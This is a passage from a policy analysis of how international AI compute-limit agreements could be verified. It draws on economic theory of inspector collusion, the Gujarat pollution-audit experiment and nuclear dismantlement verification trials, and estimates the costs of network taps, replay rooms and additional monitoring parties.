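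Economists have studied the premise about bribes most closely. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses a three-level organisation in which a *principal* hires a *supervisor* to watch an *agent*. In his example, a worker makes parts, a production engineer inspects a sample of them, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, they do best by hiding the faulty parts and sharing the extra pay. The owner then learns nothing from the engineer's reports and might as well not hire one.

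Supervision becomes useful again if the owner later learns something about the quality of the parts from another source, because the owner can then tie the engineer's pay to that information.

Tirole expects most secret rewards to take forms other than cash, because cash leaves evidence. Foremen who cover for their workers get a quiet workshop in return. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always claim to have hired them for their talent. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) finds that a firm may prefer offering a lucrative future job to paying a bribe because the job is public, which shows other regulators that the firm rewards leniency. A powerful host could similarly reward leniency with trade deals or export licences, and a small state that held a layer would understand the offer without being told.

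The host can also police such a bargain more easily than anyone else, because it knows what it did and therefore what the holder's instruments should have detected. It can tell at once whether the holder has kept quiet, while other governments may need years of experience to judge whether the holder is loyal to them.

A holder can also collude without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal in which the supervisor stops looking. Someone may later compare a false report with another record, but an inspector who never asks for the logbook leaves nothing to compare. Tirole's theory suggests one defence, because he expects organisations that fear collusion to replace their supervisors' discretion with impersonal rules. An agreement could fix the number of checks in each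 period and draw the targets at random, so that a holder who stopped looking would miss a published quota.

### Splitting what each holder knows

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing regulatory tasks among several regulators can protect against capture even if none of them is public-spirited. A hypothetical example shows how ignorance can reduce the bribe needed to keep someone silent.

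Suppose a host is hiding a training run and faces a penalty of 20 if one suspicious finding is reported and 100 if two are. A single party runs both the power meters and the network taps, and has a suspicious finding from each. The host would pay that party up to 100 to keep quiet, so a reward for honest reporting would have to exceed 100.

Now suppose different parties hold the meters and the taps. The meter holder has found something but doesn't know whether the tap holder has. The meter holder's silence saves the host 20 if the tap holder found nothing, and 80 if the tap holder is about to report a finding. A cautious meter holder asks for 20 to stay silent, because the host will pay that in either case, and the tap holder reasons the same way. A reward of slightly over 20 for each would therefore be enough to make both report.

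Laffont and Martimort's result depends on cautious offers like this, which the other side accepts whatever its circumstances. A bolder holder would ask for 80. If the host refuses and exposes the attempt, the holder gets nothing, so the demand is worth making only if the chance that the other holder has also found something is more than 25%. A large hidden training run would probably show up in both the power readings and the traffic. If the chance that the other holder has also found something is 90%, the reward has to exceed 72 for each holder.

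| Arrangement | Reward needed to beat the bribe |
|---|---|
| One holder with both findings | Over 100 |
| Two holders who make cautious demands | Over 20 each |
| Two holders, each 90% sure that the other has found something | Over 72 each |
| Two holders, and a host that knows of both findings and makes the offers | Over 80 each |
| Two holders, full penalty for either finding, reward for the first report only | Over 50, paid once |

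The fourth arrangement is probably the most realistic when the host is a state, which may well know what both holders have seen. The host would pay either holder up to 80 if it expected the other to report, so splitting the layers increases the bribe a holder gives up by reporting honestly. In the last arrangement, one report is enough to bring the full penalty, so the host has to bribe both holders. If each could earn more than 50 by reporting first, bribing both would cost the host more than the 100 it would save. However, a single fabricated report would also bring the full penalty.

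Keeping parties ignorant is hard when each holds a whole layer, because each layer is supposed to be able to catch the same violation by itself. It is easier when they hold different roles within a layer. For example, a body that holds a camera's signing key but never sees the pictures does not know how valuable a forged picture would be to the host.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying inspectors comes from factory pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for the audits of 2009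 and 2010.

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

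The other factories kept the old system and reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly. Their auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same factories, 59% were above it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention.

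The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

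Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so that honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to bring a serious penalty. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants together, but the original paper found only a small change in air pollution, which could have been chance. J-PAL also reports that Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015, with software that assigns the auditors.

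Because the factories received all the changes as a package, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

AI negotiators could copy much of this, but it solves a narrower problem than the one they may face. The reform removed the Gujarat auditors' motive, which was to win the factory's business the following year, not to pollute the rivers. The auditors also had a regulator above them that was willing to assign them and check their work. If the two strongest parties to an AI agreement both want to break it, there is no regulator above them, and they would be the main contributors to any central pool.

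### Three AI cases

Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs but exempts military sites. The United States and China both move oversized civilian projects onto such sites, and each leaves the other's alone. Smaller states that respect the cap fall further behind. The two powers control the leading chips and have the strongest claim to run the network taps and power meters. A third state might have a signing unit or a cluster of computers at the declared civilian sites, but nothing at the exempt ones. Only its intelligence service or staff inside the projects would be likely to expose the violation. It would be in the position of the outsiders who feared a joint Brazilian and Argentine bomb, but without an equivalent of the IAEA. The two powers could also write a wider exemption into the agreement, so that the projects no longer violated it.

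A government and its own laboratory are a more ordinary example of parties that may want the same violation. If the government wants the laboratory to finish a forbidden run, a national auditor has a strong incentive to work slowly. Tirole similarly observes that the American Defense Department usually takes its contractors' side when it reports to Congress. Adding domestic auditors would not help, but the rival state would still want to know about the run, so any tap or replay cluster it controls is held by a party that opposes the violation. Competing domestic laboratories would also lose if the government secretly favoured one of them, though current proposals give them no layer to hold.

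A chip seller that vouches for its customers is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor before the reform. Baker's estimate for replacing Nvidia's H100s implies a price of about $30,000 a chip, so a customer with 100,000 chips has spent about $3 billion and will probably want newer ones. A seller that reported this customer for a violation would risk losing the next order. An agreement could not assign chip sellers at random, because customers choose their chips for other reasons, but it could have the chips' reports read by someone else, chosen by lot and paid from a common fund. The seller would still control the keys and firmware behind the reports.

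| Who shares the interest | Layer that still has an opposed holder | How that holder could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading states | Third states' intelligence services; whistleblowers who can reach a third state | The two states pressure or reward the third |
| A government and its laboratory | Network taps and replay clusters that the rival state controls | The host switches them off, or the rival is cheating too |
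| A chip seller and its customers | Taps and meters from other suppliers | The seller's government gives them the same instructions |

### Holders that lose, rewards and rotation

The most direct remedy is to give a layer to a party that the violation would hurt. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a regulator that may identify with the industry it regulates, and hearings where watchdog groups can challenge its proposed rules. States without leading AI laboratories could have a similar right to see the evidence and object before a joint body closes a case. They would need specialists and access to the data to exercise this right. The larger powers could also buy them off, for example by sharing the forbidden model with them. A smaller state may also have reason to invent a violation, so its complaint should count only as a single alarm.

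Rewards for exposure encourage false alarms more directly, because a holder paid for each alarm will tend to raise more of them. The Gujarat bonuses avoided this by paying for agreement with an independent measurement, whether pollution was high or low. Where nobody can repeat the measurement, inspectors could plant a test. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the supervisor reports it. An AI inspectorate might add a fake undeclared job to the records that reach a layer holder. The host must not know which job is fake, or it could warn the holder. The parties would also have to deposit the reward money in advance with someone they could not overrule, because two governments that wanted the same violation would be very unlikely to vote to pay the person who exposed it.

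Rotation breaks up the long relationships that let people trade favours over time. Tirole thinks this is one reason why organisations use outside consultants and move their supervisors between jobs. But rotation alone did not fix the Gujarat audits. Under the old system, no firm was supposed to audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the next firm had the same reason to please its client. Rotating inspectors helps if the host is winning over individuals, but not if the inspectors' own government wants the violation, because every replacement will arrive with the same instructions. Frequent changes also waste what inspectors learn about a complicated site, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that knowledge is hard to acquire.

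### Whistleblowers and interviews

The staff of an AI project may be the last people with both the evidence and a reason to object. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to give staff an incentive to report violations. The channel would be confidential, so a worker could report a forbidden run without publishing the model's design, and the host would have less excuse to call the report a leak of secrets. Baker and colleagues also say the programme must protect workers from their own state, since a government that wants the violation can use the police and courts against them as well as dismiss them.

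The host can weaken any such programme by telling few people and picking loyal ones, which makes its effect hard to predict. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If only 20 people know, that chance falls to 18%. It is also 18% if 200 people know but each is loyal enough to have only a 0.1% chance of reporting. These figures are illustrative and assume that people decide independently, whereas one well-publicised arrest could frighten everybody at once.

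A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors, or an American who reported one to Chinese inspectors, might be charged with treason at home. If both governments were cheating, the inspectors might do nothing except pass on the engineer's name. The office that receives such reports should therefore belong to a party that neither government controls, in a country willing to take in the engineer and their family.

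Interviewing staff at random can protect whistleblowers, because being picked in a draw does not attract attention the way asking to see an inspector does. If inspectors privately interviewed a random tenth of the staff each month, 72% would have at least one interview in a year, and the host could not easily work out who had talked. A false story is also harder to keep consistent when hundreds of people have to tell it. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help too, but warn that governments could abuse it.

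Interviewers can also share the host's interest, and then they need only leave out the awkward questions. Such omissions would be easier to notice if the questions came from a fixed list and the answers went to a third state as well as to the interviewers' own government.

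## What separation costs in money, time and friction

Every extra party in a verification scheme adds practical problems. If interview answers go to a third state, for example, that state's staff will need clearance to read them, the host may object to some of those staff, and somebody has to pay for secure storage for the transcripts. Governments have run into most problems of this kind in trials of shared nuclear inspection.

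### A plutonium detector that took eleven years

In 1996, at Russia's suggestion, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began a joint study called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium and uranium from surplus weapons stayed out of the two countries' arsenals, even while some of it was still in secret forms. The two countries also had a legal duty to protect those secrets, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries get nuclear weapons.

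The study produced a model agreement between the IAEA and a nuclear-armed state. Such states normally choose which plants the IAEA may inspect (Mayhew 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). Under the model agreement, a state could not take back material it had submitted, with a few exceptions, such as material diluted until it was useless for nuclear purposes.

The three parties also worked out the requirements for a measuring system, the AVNG. It would determine whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors would see only green or red lights.

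The initiative ended in 2002, before anyone had finished the AVNG. The new governments in Washington and Moscow called the study a success and left individual states to negotiate with the IAEA, but none did, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. The IAEA had no formal way to keep the project going, so the two hosts could end the neutral party's involvement by declaring the work complete.

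The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF later built the AVNG with American money and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur 2019, *AVNG*). American designs had put the detectors in shielded boxes, but the Russians built something closer to a shielded room and relied more on software to protect secrets. Nobody has used the AVNG in an inspection. The IAEA helped with the early design but would still have to authenticate the finished system.

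Mayhew thinks the main obstacle was a loss of political interest, but the parties also had not settled how to authenticate equipment, what the scheme would cost, or when material counted as permanently out of weapons use. If the IAEA supplied an instrument, the host could examine it by secret methods, reject it without giving a reason, and perhaps never return it. The parties therefore chose to design, build, test and authenticate everything together, which was fairer but slower.

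*The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 three-way events in six years, more than one a month. Specialists began work on the instruments in December 1997, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, and the first complete system took more than eleven years. At the same pace, an AI agreement that began joint design in January 2027 would have its first complete system in 2038.

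Luke (2010), who worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories involved, calls the AVNG project's timeframe "much too long" in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*. In the early years, Russian and American specialists met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and emailed freely, but he still thinks they should have communicated more. Staff left during the project and their replacements had to catch up, and budgets and policymakers caused other delays. He concludes that adversaries can design an instrument together, but it takes a great deal of work.

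The narrowness of the task helped. The specialists had agreed on three properties of one metal and assumed from the start that all three needed an information barrier, so Russia never had to explain to the Americans which measurements would give away secrets. Negotiators for an AI agreement don't yet have a similarly short list of things to measure.

Mayhew and Luke disagree somewhat about what to do before an agreement exists. Mayhew wants specialists to keep working so that the tools are ready when politicians want them. Luke thinks that developing information barriers without a particular agreement in mind wastes money, because nobody knows what the barriers must protect. AI researchers could satisfy both by starting with parts that almost any limit on computing would need, such as network taps, and leaving the rules on what the inspector sees until later.

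Expertise in negotiating verification may also be lost. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired without a replacement, and Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, warn that future negotiators may be less capable as a result. However, Rockwood and Shea, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, say the model agreement could still be the basis for an agreement between the IAEA and a nuclear-armed state.

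### Britain and Norway swap roles

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a smaller project to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country was dismantling its weapons, without learning how to make them. According to the two governments' report, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), no nuclear power had worked with a non-nuclear state on this kind of research before.

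Norway and Britain swapped roles to avoid leaking real secrets. Norway played "Torland", which had ten bombs left and promised to dismantle them. Britain played "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors to watch Torland dismantle one. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

Each country built an information barrier from a joint design, using ordinary commercial electronics and a battery. Before use, the host could swap out any module that the inspectors wanted to check. After use, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. Both devices worked in an exercise in June 2009, about two and a half years after the first meeting. The AVNG took much longer to develop, but recognising cobalt is easier than measuring secret plutonium.

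At the mock weapons plant, the inspectors handed over their phones and watches and wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts read before returning. The hosts supplied all the equipment used there, and their staff took every measurement and applied every seal while the inspectors watched. The exercise left out authenticating the equipment, which is one of the most expensive parts of a real inspection. Even so, checking rooms and people for stray radioactive material was "very time consuming". The inspectors' contribution to the seals was glitter in glue, which was probably one of the cheapest safeguards in the plant and makes a random pattern that is easy to photograph and hard to copy.

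The project also had an independent observer, VERTIC, a non-profit organisation in London. Lord Browne writes in his preface to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, that VERTIC's involvement greatly improved the project's credibility, though he was hardly neutral, having been Britain's defence secretary when it began. An observer is cheap to add because it doesn't supply equipment or have to approve anything.

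### Friction between close allies

The United States and Britain had an advantage that rivals would lack, because a 1958 agreement lets them share classified information about nuclear weapons. If a method failed to hide a secret, the other side was allowed to see it. In a 2008 exercise, an American physicist even did the information barrier's job by hand.

Britain and the United States had trouble with each other's visits even though they were allies. When American visitors toured Britain's Burghfield weapons plant in 2002, small problems grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise, according to the American National Nuclear Security Administration (2017). When the British visited the Pantex plant in Texas in 2006, their hosts gave scripted answers to avoid revealing secrets by accident, and the visitors began to wonder whether they were talking to real staff.

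*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the largest exercise, held in 2010 and 2011, in which the Americans played "Tachonia" and the British played "Avalonia". The teams spent 18 months negotiating and preparing. In November 2011, American monitors watched the British take apart a realistic mock warhead that contained real nuclear material.

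The friction was mostly about authentication. The monitors did not expect to explain why they wanted a particular test or why they had rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say because a badly run test could lead the monitors to wrongly conclude that Avalonia was cheating. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the exercise's reviewers, who say the hosts' questions "felt intrusive and controlling". When the monitors refused to answer, the hosts doubted that they were sincere about cooperating.

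Inspectors have reason to keep their tests secret, since a dishonest host could prepare for them, but an inspector who explains nothing can reject honest equipment for political reasons. An AI agreement could let the inspector keep its test methods secret but require it to state which part failed and hand over an identical copy for a third party to test. Otherwise, the first rejected network tap could start a dispute unrelated to cheating.

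### Who pays the running costs

Mayhew reports an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the Trilateral Initiative's equipment and inspectors. The parties never agreed on an official estimate.

They also hadn't decided who would pay. In 1999, the IAEA's director general listed five possible sources of money:

- a fund of voluntary contributions;
- the regular budget, divided among member states in the usual way;
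- the regular budget, divided by the existing formula for safeguards;
- the regular budget, divided by a new formula;
- a special fund outside the regular budget, using one of these methods.

He wanted the money to be reliable and predictable. That counts against voluntary contributions, since even the OPCW's compulsory dues gave the United States leverage.

The regular budget is safer but grows slowly. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* recounts that it took years to persuade the IAEA's Board to approve a substantial increase for safeguards. An AI inspectorate that had to wait that long for money would fall far behind the data centres it was meant to check.

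Two inspectorates take up more of the host's time than one. ABACC has carried out 3,500 inspections since the early 1990s, roughly a hundred a year, and many of the plants it inspects also have to receive IAEA inspectors. Joint visits reduce this burden but make the inspectorates somewhat less independent.

### What AI monitoring adds

Retrofitting with a gateway device costs far less than replacing the chips. Cankaya and colleagues say a small demonstration needs only one server to run a model, one gateway device and one server to check the results. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. But equipping a large site would also mean buying spares for inspectors to take apart.

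*Traffic delay* would have little effect on a chatbot. The device would hold packets for between 10 and 100 milliseconds, while a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. A 500-token answer would take 15 seconds and start at most a tenth of a second late. But an automated program that sent 1,000 requests in a row, each depending on the last answer, could lose up to 100 seconds. Delays would matter far more on the links between chips during training, because the chips repeatedly wait for each other's results.

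*Storage* needs are large because the host has to keep the data behind every hash. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token leaves the building in about 200 bytes of packaging. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the host has to store 80 gigabytes a second, or about 7 petabytes a day. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte, the disks to keep a year of this data would cost about $50 million, less than 1% of the $6 billion that the chips cost. This is consistent with Cankaya and colleagues' claim that storage is a negligible part of a data centre's costs. Compression would lower the cost further, since the packaging is highly repetitive. The inspector needs much less space, about 11 terabytes a day if it keeps one 256-bit hash for every hundred packets.

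The other costs have no measured figures for AI, so the numbers here only illustrate how they grow.

*The risk of leaking trade secrets* rises with the number of parties that can see them. If each party has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of a leak is 5.9% with three parties and 9.6% with five. But a party that reads a power meter or holds a camera's key doesn't need the model weights, so newcomers should get jobs like these first.

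*Duplicated clearance* grows faster than the number of parties. If every party supplies one device and checks everyone else's, two parties need two checks, three need six and five need twenty. The AI companies' consent also matters. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers a detailed hardware inventory for data centres, modelled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material. She thinks developers might cooperate more willingly if the inventories stayed confidential, but rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand them.

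*Vetoes* are a problem when the scheme needs every holder's agreement to keep running. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of blocking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 9.8% with two holders and 22.6% with five.

### The price of one arrangement

Suppose States A and B each put a site with 100,000 chips under an agreement, and both sites only run finished models for customers. Each state keeps its own chips. The network taps contain parts from both states. Neutral State C runs a small sealed replay room at each site, so model weights never leave the building. The prices below are rough assumptions, except for the storage cost, which follows from the calculation above. Engineers and inspectors cost $300,000 each a year.

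| Part | Who pays | Cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's own chips | Host | Nothing extra | Host; its chip supplier, by withholding firmware |
| Joint design of the taps by 40 engineers over three years | A and B, for their own engineers | $36 million | Either state, by rejecting the design |
| Taps and spares for both sites | A and B equally | $20 million | Host, by cutting the power; inspector, by stopping its own parts |
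| One year of stored traffic at both sites | Host | $50 million | Host, by losing the data |
| Two replay rooms | A and B, in advance | $60 million | C; the host, by closing the room |
| C's 50 staff for five years | A and B, in advance | $75 million | C |

Setting up the scheme and running it for five years costs $241 million in total. This is about 4% of the $6 billion cost of the chips at both sites, which seems affordable for two governments that want the agreement. If the joint design took eleven years, as the AVNG did, the engineers would cost another $96 million. The delay would be worse than the expense, because the sites would run without taps for eight more years.

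Stoppages could cost more than any of the equipment. If the chips at one site lose their value over five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million, not counting lost sales. If the chips must stay off whenever monitoring is down, a 30-day dispute over one tap would cost the host about $49 million. A complete second set of taps would cost $10 million, about the same as six idle days. Spare equipment is therefore worth buying if the inspector can switch to it without repeating certification.

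The replay rooms are a weak point because State A could win over State C, which could then report that false records matched. A and B could each put their own machines in the sealed room at the other's site, as in Cankaya's design. This would add some equipment and another check, but it would be cheaper than bringing in a fourth state.

### When another holder is not worth adding

Suppose State D offers to run a fourth independent layer. If its staff cost as much as C's, the layer would cost $15 million a year. If D can also halt the sites, and there is a 5% chance each year that it does so for 30 days, the expected loss is another $5 million a year. In the earlier calculation, a fourth holder reduced the share of missed violations from 7.1% to 5.6%, so the parties would pay about $20 million a year to lower that share by 1.5 percentage points.

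The parties might do better by replacing one of the three holders with a state that a violation would hurt. If that cut the chance of all three colluding from 5% to 3%, the parties would miss 5.1% of violations, fewer than with four holders, at about the same running cost. The collusion estimate is a guess.

A holder is not worth adding if it shares a supplier with an existing holder or depends on the host for money. A holder that watches the declared sites is also not worth adding when the most likely way to cheat is a hidden data centre. In that case, the $20 million would be better spent looking for hidden chips.

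A state that insists on taking part could instead join as an observer, as VERTIC did. It could read the inspection reports, watch the random selection of devices and publish its objections. If the state proved useful, the parties could give it a device later. Removing a device holder that has a veto would be much harder, because it could block its own removal.
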